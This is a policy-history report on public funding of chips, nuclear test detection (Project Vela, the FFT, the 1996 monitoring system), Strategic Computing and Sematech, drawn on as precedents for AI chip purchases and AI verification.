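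Public money supported some of the research behind the chip. The Defense Department paid for about a quarter of Bell Laboratories' transistor research in the 1950s, according to the National Research Council. After Kilby's demonstration, the Air Force gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to design and make silicon circuits, then a contract to improve production methods. In 1961 the company showed officials and engineers two small computers with the same function, one made with chips and the other with separate parts. Other firms that had only been watching then began chip research with their own money.

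The government was better as a customer than as a research sponsor. In 1959 Western Electric and eight established vacuum tube makers received 78% of federal semiconductor research money but accounted for only 37% of sales. Newer firms, such as Texas Instruments, accounted for 69% of military sales. Langlois and Steinmueller attribute the difference to military buyers choosing whichever firms could meet their needs. A buyer can test what each firm delivers and doesn't have to guess which will succeed, as a research office does.

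Purchases also paid for reliability testing. The MIT laboratory that designed the Apollo computer tested its chips so extensively that Air Force Systems Command considered the results the best reliability data available. They indicated an expected life of 20 million hours per chip, or more than 2,000 years. Engineers estimate such long lifetimes by testing many chips at once and counting the failures. At that failure rate, a computer with 4,000 chips would average one chip failure every seven months, which was acceptable for a moon flight of less than two weeks.

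Military contracts reduced other risks. Progress payments gave manufacturers cash before they delivered. The armed services also wanted more than one supplier for each part, so companies had to share production knowledge with competitors. Slomovic reports that newer firms often welcomed this, because a second supplier made customers more willing to adopt an unfamiliar chip.

Companies might have built the same industry without these orders. Slomovic thinks the Bell telephone system would probably have used transistors for switching anyway, and that computers would probably have grown large enough eventually to require something like the chip. On this view, the government started the industry a few years early at most. But Kilby's employer apparently had the military market in mind when he made his circuit, so the prospect of government orders may have encouraged even the inventions that companies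 financed themselves.

### VHSIC

By 1979 the military bought only about 10% of the semiconductors that American firms sold on the open market. Its share of all American production was smaller, because this figure leaves out chips that companies such as IBM made for their own use. Military orders had also become less attractive because the Pentagon wanted chips that could withstand extreme temperatures and radiation, and expected manufacturers to keep making the same part for as long as a weapon was in service. Chipmakers preferred to design for larger markets, and the chips in American weapons fell behind the best commercial ones.

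The Pentagon responded with the Very High Speed Integrated Circuits program, or VHSIC, which ran from 1980 to 1990. It paid six contractors to develop chips with features 1.25 microns (thousandths of a millimeter) wide, then paid three of them to shrink the features to 0.5 microns. Its budget started at about $200 million and was approaching $1 billion by 1988. Contractors had added about $300 million of their own.

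Much of the VHSIC program succeeded technically. All six first-round contractors delivered working systems, though only IBM, which had promised a single chip, met the original schedule. IBM announced a functioning chip from the second round in May 1988. The program also produced VHDL, a circuit-description language that commercial engineers adopted.

Getting the chips into weapons was harder. According to Slomovic, only one aircraft, the F-111D, was receiving circuit cards with VHSIC chips in 1988. Contractors blamed the managers of weapons programs, who did not want to risk their schedules on unproven chips that also cost more than older ones. Congress's audit office, the GAO (1985), had recommended that the Pentagon drop a planned $62.2 million in further subsidies for putting the chips into weapons, but the Pentagon rejected the advice. In 1990, Killingsworth and Jarvaise still found the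 chips' effect on costs uncertain for almost every stage of a weapon's life (*VHSIC Electronics and the Cost of Air Force Avionics in the 1990s*).

The program's official final report, *Very High Speed Integrated Circuits* (VHSIC Program Office, 1990), is more positive and describes steady adoption in both defense and commercial industry. But the office was judging its own work, and commercial firms were already moving in the same direction. Intel refused to take part, partly because security rules might have restricted what it could sell. In 1988, without VHSIC money, it was preparing the 80486, a processor with more than a million transistors and 1-micron features.

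### When buying changes a technology

The Minuteman missile and VHSIC chip programs suggest that public purchases steer a technology only when the state accounts for a large share of demand. In 1963, chipmakers had almost no customers other than the government. By the 1980s, a chipmaker could ignore the Pentagon and lose less than a tenth of its market. Spending more does not make up for a smaller share. The government spent twice as much on chips in 1968 as in 1965, but its share of demand fell from 72% to 37%, so manufacturers had more reason to design for other customers.

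The comparison is imperfect, because VHSIC was mostly a research program, while Minuteman's managers had already decided to use the chips they were paying for. VHSIC struggled partly because its sponsors could not make weapons managers buy the resulting chips. Minuteman also needed small size and reliability, which other customers soon wanted too, whereas few companies needed protection from radiation.

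The American military preferred silicon transistors, which worked over a wider range of temperatures than germanium ones but cost more. European and Japanese manufacturers, whose main market was consumer products, concentrated on germanium. As silicon replaced germanium, Japan's transistor imports grew by 45% a year from 1961 and passed its exports in 1968. Langlois and Steinmueller conclude that without military demand, American firms would probably have developed more like European and Japanese ones. But the United States also had a much larger computer industry, and computers benefited from silicon's speed.

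A government's influence as a buyer depends on its share of purchases of a particular product. In 1965 the American government bought 28% of the country's semiconductors but 72% of its microchips. A state with a modest budget can still have influence if it buys a product early or chooses one with few other customers, and Britain's recent commitments to buy AI chips can be judged by whether they do either. A state can also influence a technology through the specifications it sets. When the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore ordered a supercomputer in 1955, it required bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes, so companies that wanted the contract had to learn how.

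## Detecting nuclear tests

The closest precedent for public spending on AI verification is the American effort to detect secret nuclear tests. The government wanted a dependable way to tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake. Before 1960, the United States spent only about $0.7 million a year on pure seismology, the study of earthquakes and the waves they send through the ground, according to Richards and Zavales's *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996). From late 1959 through 1969, the government's test-detection program spent $202 million on seismology, or about $20 million a year, according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997).

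### Explosions and earthquakes

Earthquakes and underground explosions both send out several kinds of waves. The fastest is the P-wave, which compresses and stretches rock much as sound does air. Seismologists compare its arrival times at several stations to work out where it started. They describe its size by a magnitude, and each extra unit means the ground moved ten times as far.

In 1958 experts accepted only one way of distinguishing explosions from earthquakes, the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes rock outward on all sides, so every distant station should first record an upward movement, while in an earthquake some stations should first record a downward one. A single clear downward first movement would therefore rule out an explosion. But a weak P-wave often grows gradually out of the background noise, making the direction of the first movement impossible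 to tell. Western experts also pointed out that a country could disguise an explosion by switching a few wires in its own stations.

They had data from only one fully contained underground nuclear explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test in Nevada in September 1957. (A kiloton is the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.) The US Atomic Energy Commission first announced that instruments had detected Rainier only up to 250 miles (about 400 kilometers) away. After scientists protested, it raised the distance to 3,700 kilometers because of a recording from Alaska. That recording contained many other signals of similar size from the same day. About ten earthquakes a day produce waves as large as Rainier's, so a station that records such a wave may not have detected a test.

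### From Geneva to Project Vela

President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a monitoring system before diplomats negotiated a ban. Experts from eight countries met in Geneva on July 1, 1958. The size of the network depended on the smallest explosion it had to identify. American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land stations, each with about ten seismometers, and ten ships. Its designer expected it to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the remaining events, which the Soviets estimated at 20 a year and the Americans at 100.

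Formal negotiations between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began on October 31. The agreement on monitoring was already in trouble, because American underground tests that month produced weaker signals than the experts had expected. In January 1959 the chief American negotiator told his Soviet counterpart that the Geneva system would meet its 90% standard only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the Soviet Union and China had 100 to 500 earthquakes a year that nobody could distinguish from five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales put the real number at about zero, but seismologists did not know this until the early 1970s. Physicists at RAND had meanwhile calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity could weaken its signal by a factor of up to 300.

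Eisenhower's science adviser appointed a panel under the physicist Lloyd Berkner to find out whether better seismology could rescue the system. Most observatories had no properly calibrated instruments at the end of the Second World War, and the field still depended mainly on a few dedicated people with little money, according to the National Academies' *Early History of Seismic Networks and Instrumentation*. In March 1959 the Berkner Panel recommended ten times as many seismometers at each station, unmanned stations in earthquake zones, and modern instruments for 100 to 200 existing observatories. It proposed spending about $18 million a year on this work and another $12 million a year for two years on experimental explosions.

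On September 2, 1959, the Defense Department assigned the research to its Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA). The program became Project Vela. Its largest part, Vela Uniform, dealt with underground tests, and another part developed satellites to detect explosions in the atmosphere and space. Vela Uniform cost $10 million in its first fiscal year. Bates (1961), in *Vela Uniform*, reported that it was spending at a rate of $66 million a year by January 1961 and called it the country's largest project in earth science. That rate covered experimental explosions as well as seismology. The government later postponed the nuclear explosions, which may be why average spending on seismology over the decade was so much lower.

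The Vela program began in 1959, nearly four years before the 1963 test-ban treaty and ten months after formal negotiations opened. Sandia Lab News, published by a laboratory that worked on the satellites, also dates the program to 1959, and Bates wrote that Eisenhower announced its expansion in May 1960 "to support these negotiations". Some AI policy papers mistakenly describe Vela as a response to the treaty, an easy mistake because the first Vela satellites went into orbit in October 1963, the month the treaty took effect. Vela is thus a precedent for funding verification research before a treaty exists. It is not a precedent for funding it before governments have begun to negotiate, which some proposals for an AI equivalent would require.

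It is less clear whose need Vela met. The Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission both opposed a test ban, according to *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998). The pressure for better verification came from the White House and the State Department. But the military could still use the research, because it needed to know what the Soviet Union was testing with or without a treaty. The Air Force office responsible for detecting foreign tests gave ARPA technical help from the start.

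More data did not at first bring the two sides closer. When American and Soviet scientists met again in Geneva in late 1959, they argued over how to convert an explosion's yield, *Y*, in kilotons, into a magnitude, *M*. The Americans proposed *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*. The Soviets left out some of the measurements, recalculated others and arrived at *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. A one-kiloton explosion would have a magnitude of 3.65 under the American formula and 4.2 under the Soviet one. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a half-unit difference changes the number of possible false alarms by a factor of about three. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year exceeded the magnitude of a one-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets first estimated 7,400 and then 3,000.

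Barth found that the scientists divided along national lines on almost every unresolved question, including the quality of one American seismograph. But national loyalty does not explain everything. Hans Bethe, a leading American supporter of a test ban, presented the calculations on hiding explosions in cavities, although they weakened the case for a ban.

### A network and two large arrays

Vela's most widely used product was the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network. The US Coast and Geodetic Survey installed the first station in 1961 and eventually equipped 123. Each had six seismometers, three for rapid vibrations and three for slow ones, along with a clock accurate to one part in ten million. A calibration pulse at the beginning and end of every recording showed how the instrument had responded. This let researchers compare a signal's strength in, say, Bolivia and Norway, which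 they could seldom do before.

By 1967 Vela had contributed about $9 million to the network, American institutions more than $2.7 million and foreign ones perhaps more than $6.5 million, or about $150,000 per station in total, according to the National Academies' *The Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network* (1977). A Pentagon-sponsored study in 1960 had estimated that just 21 monitoring posts inside the Soviet Union would cost $1 billion to $5 billion. Its plan included large airfields and icebreakers, and officials rejected it within weeks. The network was much cheaper because it mostly used existing institutions in willing countries, though it had no stations where the United States most wanted them. The Americans presented it to the host countries as basic science and did not disclose its full surveillance purpose, according to the historical study *seismograph diplomacy*.

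The large arrays were meant to pick up weaker signals. An array combines many seismometers spread over a wide area. A wave from a distant explosion reaches them at slightly different times, so a computer shifts the recordings until the wave lines up and then adds them together. Adding *n* recordings makes the signal *n* times as large. If the noise at each instrument is independent, it grows only by a factor of √*n*, so the ratio of signal to noise improves by √*n*. The computer has to repeat this with different time shifts for every region the array monitors.

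ARPA built an array of 525 seismometers in eastern Montana, in a rough circle 200 kilometers across. *Communications for large aperture seismic array project* (Hatch and Robinson, 1966) describes their arrangement in 21 groups of 25. By the square-root rule, 525 instruments could make a signal about 23 times as clear, but the real gain was smaller because neighboring instruments pick up some of the same noise. Communication lines carried the signals to a data center in Billings, where several digital computers processed them, according to Lincoln Laboratory, the MIT research center that evaluated the array. A second large array, NORSAR in Norway, was closer to the Soviet test sites, and in 1973 it became one of the first places outside the United States connected to the ARPANET.

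### The fast Fourier transform

Test detection also helped prompt the fast Fourier transform, one of the most useful algorithms in computing. Seismologists often need to know how much of a signal consists of fast vibrations and how much of slow ones. A Fourier transform shows this by rewriting a recording as a sum of regular waves of different frequencies. For a recording with *N* measurements, the transform has *N* values, and calculating each one directly uses all *N* measurements, so the work grows as *N*².

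At a meeting of President Kennedy's science advisers in 1963, the mathematician John Tukey showed the physicist Richard Garwin a shortcut. If *N* is the product of two numbers, *a* and *b*, the calculation splits into smaller transforms that share intermediate results, and the work falls to *N*(*a* + *b*). Splitting the smaller transforms again and again reduces it to about *N* log₂ *N*. For a recording of 2,048 measurements, the numbers are:

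| Method | Formula | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | *N*² | 4,194,304 |
| One split, into 32 × 64 | *N*(32 + 64) | 196,608 |
| Repeated splitting | *N* log₂ *N* | 22,528 |

The full method needs 186 times fewer operations, so a calculation that had taken three hours would take about a minute.

Tukey had been one of the American scientists in Geneva in 1959, where he attacked the Soviets' statistics. Garwin took his notes to IBM's research center, where James Cooley, who had just started there, was assigned to write a program. Garwin told him it was for studying a helium crystal. Cooley put his own research first until Garwin's phone calls, some of them to Cooley's manager, changed his mind. In *The Re-Discovery of the Fast Fourier Transform Algorithm*, Cooley (1987) recalls learning later that Garwin was far more interested in detecting nuclear explosions from a distance,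 because the Soviet Union would not accept inspections. Garwin also wanted to track submarines by sound.

Cooley and Tukey published the algorithm in April 1965. A geophysicist at IBM tried it on 2,048 measurements of an Alaskan earthquake, and it sped up the calculation as much as expected. Vela contractors soon adopted it. *Finite Fourier Transform Theory and Its Application to the Computation of Convolutions* (McCowan, 1967) describes methods for the program's seismic data laboratory.

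The government did not pay for the algorithm's invention. Cooley worked for IBM, which put the algorithm in the public domain. Carl Friedrich Gauss had the essential idea more than a century earlier, and at least one other researcher rediscovered it independently in the 1960s. The test-ban negotiations gave Garwin a reason to hurry, but somebody would probably have published the algorithm within a few years without them, because engineers working on speech and music needed it too.

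### Three inspections or seven

The Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy, while the United States would not accept a ban on underground tests without inspections. In 1960 the United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory. Vela's research then reduced the expected number of suspicious events. Earlier estimates, based on records from 1932 and 1936, had put the number of shallow Soviet earthquakes above magnitude 4.75 at about 100 a year. Better data cut that to about 40, of which only 10 to 15 would remain unidentified. The United States lowered its demand to between eight and ten inspections a year in late 1962, and to seven by early 1963. The Soviet Union never offered more than three.

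Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that three and seven inspections a year were both political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept, rather than findings from seismology. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that 15 unidentified events occur in a year and three of them are secret tests. If inspectors choose events at random and never miss a test they visit, three inspections have a 52% chance of finding at least one test, and seven have an 88% chance. Seismologists could improve these estimates, but they could not determine whether a 52% risk of exposure would deter the Soviet Union, or how much spying four more visits would allow.

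The gap of four inspections was one of several obstacles. The two sides still disagreed about inspection procedures and how many automatic stations the Soviet Union would accept. In Washington, critics argued that the Soviets could hide tests in cavities, and Romney testified that this might weaken signals by a factor of 200. Richards and Zavales doubt that the Senate would have approved a complete ban even if Kennedy and Khrushchev had agreed on the number of inspections.

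The treaty that negotiators finished in July 1963 therefore banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground. It contained no verification provisions because each side could detect the banned tests with its own equipment. To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised to continue underground testing and to improve monitoring. Vela survived the treaty partly because the Chiefs' support depended on it. Over the next three decades, the nuclear powers carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

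The most useful method of telling explosions from earthquakes came too late for the negotiations. Besides fast P-waves, both produce slower waves that travel along the earth's surface, and those from explosions are much weaker. In 1963 Columbia University researchers compared more than 100 earthquakes with 35 explosions. When the P-waves were equally strong, most of the earthquakes had surface waves five to ten times as large as the largest from any explosion. A later study of Nevada found an average difference of 0.8 magnitude units, or a factor of about six.

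The standardized network's stations could record these slow waves. For events of magnitude 4.5 or more, seismologists could identify about 90% as earthquakes because they were too deep or too far out at sea to be tests, and could use surface waves to classify the rest. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, although the network still needed more stations to cover Eurasia. Nobody could have assured the Senate of this in 1963. Hiding tests in cavities also proved harder than many had expected. Vela budgeted $3.2 million in 1962 to build a cavity for a small experimental explosion, but by 1965 it had spent more than that without starting construction.

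### Money after the treaty

ARPA's spending on seismic research fell sharply in the 1970s. The National Research Council gives these budgets, without adjusting for inflation:

| Year | Seismic research budget |
|---|---|
| 1970 | $31 million |
| 1972 | $19 million |
| 1974 | $10 million |
| 1977 | $11 million |
| 1979 | $8 million |
| 1982 | $18 million |
| 1987 | $16 million |

Negotiations did not always bring more money. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, and in the late 1970s governments again considered a complete ban. Yet the budget reached its lowest point in 1979. ARPA had already paid for the most expensive equipment, and seismologists had solved much of the original problem. Ford Aerospace, the contractor that ran the Montana array, dismantled it in the second half of 1978 (Ford Aerospace, *Montana large aperture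 seismic array*).

The standardized network nearly collapsed. It cost less than $1 million a year to run, and its data had helped to establish plate tectonics, the theory that the earth's surface consists of moving plates. But around 1967 the Defense Department began to withdraw its money, and no civilian agency fully replaced it. The National Science Foundation provided $283,500 a year through 1972. When the US Geological Survey asked for direct funding for fiscal year 1976, its parent department removed the request, and the White House budget office removed another the next year. By then, technicians had not visited three-quarters of the stations in five years, according to the National Academies. Funding fell as the military need became less urgent, even though the market-failure argument for public money was as strong as ever. Researchers all over the world used the data, and no company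 could charge them for it.

### The 1988 experiments

The 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but a dispute over verification delayed its ratification for 16 years. Such large explosions were easy to detect, but it was hard to convert their magnitude into a yield, because hard rock transmits an explosion's energy better than soft rock, and seismic waves weaken more when leaving some regions than others.

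Richards and Zavales give two formulas that seismologists later derived, *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y* for Nevada and *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y* for the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. By the second formula, a Soviet test at the 150-kiloton limit has a magnitude of about 6.08. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that magnitude would calculate a yield of about 470 kilotons and accuse the Soviets of a serious violation.

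At a summit in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to settle the matter by experiment. In the Joint Verification Experiment, they exploded one nuclear device in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and another near Semipalatinsk on September 14, and scientists from both countries measured the yield at each site. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to accept its preferred method, CORRTEX, which calculates the yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the bomb. A White House statement at the Reagan Library (1988) called the method effective and nonintrusive, though it requires foreign technicians at a nuclear test site.

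The experiment led to an agreed verification protocol, and the treaty took effect in 1990, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Lab-to-Lab*. The measurements followed political agreement within nine months. Both governments could move quickly because their laboratories already had the instruments and the people. The dispute was never purely technical, however, and van der Vink and Paine (1993) concluded in *The Politics of Verification* that some participants had misused technical arguments to protect continued testing.

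### The 1996 monitoring system

Formal negotiations on a complete ban resumed in January 1994 and produced a treaty in 1996. Its International Monitoring System includes 170 seismic stations, about as many as the experts had proposed in 1958. Fifty send data continuously, and the other 120 supply it on request. Separate networks detect sound waves in the air and the oceans and sample the air for radioactive particles. The 50 main stations alone can detect events down to about magnitude 3.25 in Eurasia and North America, which is far better than the 1960 designers expected from all 170.

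The United States did much of its work on the system before the treaty, and some before the negotiations. In the 1980s ARPA set up a center for seismic data, which it later developed into the prototype of the treaty's International Data Centre. The monitoring network was already partly operating in 1995. By then the United States had funded test detection for more than 35 years, so negotiators could build on working equipment instead of waiting for research.

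In fiscal year 1997, the first after countries adopted the treaty, the United States budgeted $98.7 million for research and development on test-ban monitoring. The Energy Department had $69.6 million, divided among four national laboratories, some of which were also developing computer simulations to replace nuclear tests. Its budget included $45.1 million for satellites and $11.6 million for seismic methods. The Defense Department had $29.1 million, of which $20.3 million was for developing the data center. The main funds for universities and some contractors had totaled about $12 million a year in 1995 and 1996. In 1997 the Defense Department program that replaced them had $8.8 million, and the Energy Department had almost eliminated its own outside grants.

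## Competition with Japan in the 1980s

In June 1961 ARPA, the Pentagon agency that was also running Project Vela, started a computing program with $5.8 million, partly because the Air Force had a large computer it no longer needed. The computer had been intended as a backup for the Air Force's SAGE air-defense system, and the contractor that wrote SAGE's software was short of work. In October 1962 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider took over the program, which became the Information Processing Techniques Office (IPTO). Licklider believed that computers would be of little help to commanders until people could work with them directly, so he paid universities to make that possible.

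By 1965 IPTO was spending $15 million a year. According to the National Research Council, computing suited ARPA because no branch of the armed forces had a strong claim to it. Each IPTO director could also choose his successor, which kept the office's goals steady. The Cold War mattered too, since the government had created ARPA in response to Sputnik and President Kennedy wanted better systems for commanding forces. IPTO was not trying to match a foreign computing program at the time, but twenty years later it received a large funding increase for artificial intelligence, partly because Japan had started such a program.

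### The Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982 to develop computers that could reason, understand speech and translate languages. It spent about $400 million on the project.

The researchers wanted computers to draw conclusions from facts and rules. A program might contain a list of parents and their children, and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. To find Ann's grandchildren, the computer would look up her children and then each child's children. If Ann had four children, four processors could look up their children at the same time. The project therefore built computers with many processors working in parallel, and aimed for up to a billion such deductions per second.

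Foreign governments took the plan seriously partly because of Japan's success with chips. *SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) explains that people in Japan and the United States believed joint research projects in the late 1970s had greatly improved Japanese chipmaking. Britain responded in 1983 with the Alvey program, which paid companies and universities to work together on chips, software and AI. Its budget was about £350 million over five years, including about £200 million from the government. The United States began the Strategic Computing Initiative in the same year and had spent $1 billion on it by 1993, more than twice the cost of the Japanese project.

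The Fifth Generation project produced parallel computers, but they found few customers because ordinary computers had become much faster and cheaper. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, conclude that the project strengthened Japan's computer research but that the American lead in AI and software grew. They add that even some supporters of the American program, Strategic Computing, thought Japan had already chosen the wrong approach when the United States responded. If so, the American program deserves little credit for keeping the United States ahead.

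### Three military applications

Japan was only one reason for Strategic Computing. President Reagan was expanding the defense budget, and Robert Kahn, IPTO's director, believed that chips, parallel computers and AI software were all ready for rapid progress. But the argument about Japan was especially useful in Congress, where many members found Japan's project more alarming than the Soviet Union, according to Roland and Shiman. Researchers saw Japan's project both as a threat and as a way to get more money.

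DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (October 1983) proposed spending about $600 million over five years, including $50 million in fiscal year 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986. Because this was in addition to IPTO's existing budget, most computer scientists had little reason to object, though some opposed the military uses.

The goal was very broad: "machine intelligence technology" that would make the country both safer and richer. Kahn wanted to fund promising research and see what uses emerged. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on specific military applications, which generals and members of Congress would find easier to understand than faster processors. They settled on three:

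| Application | Goal in 1983 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous land vehicle | Drive up to 50 km across country, at speeds up to 60 km/h | Averaged 14 km/h in its 1987 demonstration; DARPA canceled it in 1988 |
| Pilot's associate | Monitor the aircraft and advise the pilot by voice during combat | A successful demonstration in 1988, but no operational use by 2000 |
| Battle management | Predict an enemy's actions and compare possible responses | The Navy was routinely using one part by 1987 |

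DARPA expected each application to create demand for better AI software, which would need faster computers, which would need better chips. For example, DARPA estimated that the vehicle's vision software would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions per second, while the most powerful conventional computers ran 30 million to 40 million. The vehicle therefore needed a computer roughly 250 to 3,300 times as fast, which also had to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less than a kilowatt.

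This plan required engineers to design the vehicle before the technology for it existed. Martin Marietta, the main contractor, held its first demonstration in May 1985, but MIT did not receive its vision research contract until August, and other researchers waited until 1986 for theirs. The company therefore used mostly commercial equipment. At the demonstration, the vehicle followed a road for about a kilometer at walking speed. Engineers then struggled with shadows, sunlight and dirt on the pavement, and found that different conditions needed different software.

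Martin Marietta met most of its demonstration targets, but preparing for the demonstrations left little time to test the researchers' more ambitious ideas. In the summer of 1987 the vehicle crossed open country on a route it had planned itself, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. DARPA nevertheless abandoned the remaining milestones after a review that November. The Army was the obvious customer, but it had no requirement for a robotic combat vehicle and showed little interest.

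The Navy, by contrast, worked closely with DARPA on battle management. At its Pacific Fleet headquarters, it tested an expert system for tracking ships' readiness and choosing which to send on a mission. An expert system is a program that applies rules collected from human specialists. By 1987 the program could do in 90 minutes work that took the staff 15 hours. It did much less than DARPA had described in 1983, but it saved time on a job the Navy already had to do.

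Some of the underlying research did better than the applications. Speech recognition and language software met or exceeded the 1983 goals. Officials said a program used to plan military transport saved enough money during the 1991 Gulf War to repay all of Strategic Computing's spending on AI. Roland and Shiman repeat this claim but give no calculation to support it.

### Budget cuts and a new goal

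Strategic Computing never received the amounts that DARPA had planned. Roland and Shiman give these figures:

| Fiscal year | Original plan | Actual funding |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $104 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |
| 1990 | – | less than $100 million |

The 1985 shortfall came largely from moving some chip research to Reagan's missile-defense program. For 1986, Congress cut military research and passed a law requiring automatic reductions in the federal deficit. Reagan exempted missile defense and military pay, so other defense programs absorbed more of the cuts. The 1986 figure excludes $12 million that Congress reserved for a computing center at Syracuse University. DARPA's new leaders preferred other projects, such as a very fast aircraft that received $100 million in 1987.

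Jack Schwartz, who took charge of DARPA's computing office in 1987, doubted that more money would solve AI's problems. He thought computers were still too slow and the main ideas too weak, and he compared the effort to rowing to the moon. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. Schwartz favored parallel computers, which were improving quickly.

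DARPA then gradually replaced its goal of machine intelligence with a computing speed of a trillion operations per second. To justify such computers, officials pointed to "grand challenges," difficult scientific problems that needed a great deal of calculation. Roland and Shiman think officials chose the problems to suit machines that DARPA was already developing. The change in goals resembles Cohen and Noll's prediction that officials will redefine the goals of a struggling program, though scientists did want faster computers. In 1993 congressional auditors criticized DARPA for emphasizing hardware over software when parallel computers were still too hard to program. Thinking Machines, one of the two companies DARPA had favored, filed for bankruptcy the following year.

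### Sematech

Japanese chipmakers were a more immediate threat because they were already taking sales from American companies. In 1987 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that American weapons would soon depend on foreign chips. It argued that the military relied on advanced electronics, and that only companies selling large numbers of chips commercially could afford to stay ahead in making them. Military orders alone could no longer keep American factories competitive, so the Pentagon could protect its own supply only by helping the commercial industry.

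According to Flamm and Wang, the report played an important part in the government's decision to support Sematech, a research consortium of 14 American chipmakers. The Defense Department paid half of Sematech's planned budget of $200 million a year, and the companies paid the other half. Under the original terms, each company contributed 1% of its chip revenue, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The money funded shared manufacturing research, whereas current American chip awards mainly help individual companies build factories. Sematech turned away NEC of Japan in 1988, even though NEC had a plant in the United States.

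Sematech changed direction several times in its first few years. It focused increasingly on improving the equipment and materials that chipmakers bought from suppliers, which could benefit all its members. After a reorganization in 1992, it also tried to shorten the time between generations of manufacturing technology. Three members left that year. Public funding was due to end in 1992, and Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992), an attack on the consortium, reported a campaign for five more years of federal money. The subsidy continued until fiscal year 1996.

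### What economists found

Research by one company often helps its competitors. If firm 1 spends *H*₁ on research and firm 2 spends *H*₂, firm 1 benefits as if it had spent *H*₁ + β*H*₂, where β is the fraction of firm 2's research that spills over. When β is high, firms underinvest in research, and a consortium could correct this by getting its members to commit to more. Or it could save them money by sharing results. Two firms planning to spend $10 million each on the same project could do it once for $5 million each, and both would learn just as much.

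In *High-tech R&D subsidies*, Irwin and Klenow (1996) compared the research spending of Sematech's members with that of other American chipmakers. They found that membership slightly reduced research spending relative to sales, though the result was only marginally significant. They concluded that Sematech mostly helped its members avoid duplicate research. In their view, this did not justify a subsidy, because companies could save this money without the government's help.

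Flamm and Wang dispute that conclusion. When β is low, a company's research mainly helps it take sales from competitors, so companies that plan their research together may agree to do less of it. Lower spending therefore does not show whether members were sharing results or coordinating their budgets. They also cite Kenneth Arrow's point that an inventor may gain less than society does even if nobody copies the invention. There is also some evidence of spillovers. John Horrigan found that Sematech's technical announcements raised the share prices of members that both made and used chips, such as IBM, and seemed to help some companies outside the consortium.

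American chipmakers regained the lead in world sales in the early 1990s, and many people in the industry gave Sematech some credit. Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing* contrasts the favorable verdict that Congress's auditors reached in 1992 with Irwin and Klenow's findings. But American firms also benefited from Intel's success with microprocessors and from Korean competition with Japanese memory chips. Sematech's members reportedly accounted for at least 75% of American chip sales, so there were few similar companies to compare them with. Economists have therefore shown neither that Sematech caused the recovery nor that it made no difference.

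After the subsidy ended, the members paid more than before. They evidently found the research worthwhile, which weakens the case for subsidizing it for so long. But they might never have started without public money, because competitors had to agree on a program before any of them knew whether it would work.

### How long the money lasted

Strategic Computing's budget peaked in its fifth year, and Sematech's subsidy lasted about eight years. IPTO operated for 24 years before DARPA merged it into a larger computing office in 1986. Alvey and the Fifth Generation had fixed terms, so their ending is weak evidence that political support declined.

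The American cuts began in 1986, when Japan's AI project was still running and concern about Japanese chips was growing, so the project's failure does not explain them. Fear of Japan helped Strategic Computing get started, but officials worried about Japan could just as easily support other programs, such as Sematech.

Projects with a military customer were better protected, but not completely. Army officers liked DARPA's battle-planning software, and the Army was preparing to take it over while Schwartz was cutting other AI projects. The Air Force supported the pilot's associate, and its two contractor teams paid half the cost of their work. DARPA still ordered the project in 1988 to abandon experiments in favor of low-risk development, partly because of pressure to deliver usable products. When DARPA returned to robotic ground vehicles in the 1990s, it made sure the Army shared the cost.

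Competition with Japan could also become a political liability. In January 1990 federal agencies planning a supercomputing program decided to emphasize the country's need for the technology instead of competitiveness, which sounded too much like the industrial policy that President Bush's advisers opposed. Three months later the administration removed DARPA's director, Craig Fields. Critics had attacked his spending on display technology as interference in a commercial race with Japan. The supercomputing program went ahead, and the White House requested $638 million for it across several agencies for fiscal year 1992.

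Sematech outlasted the rivalry by opening its membership to foreign companies. It began working with them in 1995, and by 2003 five of its 13 members were foreign.

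## Computer simulation in place of nuclear tests

The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests from 1945 to 1992, and a test usually settled whether a weapon worked. In September 1992 Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on underground tests. President Clinton extended it and in August 1995 decided to seek a treaty banning even the smallest nuclear explosions. A seismic network could show whether other countries were testing, but not whether American weapons still worked. According to GAO's *DOE Needs to Improve Oversight of the $5 Billion Strategic Computing Initiative* (1999), the United States would also have to keep those weapons longer than planned, because it could not test new designs to replace them.

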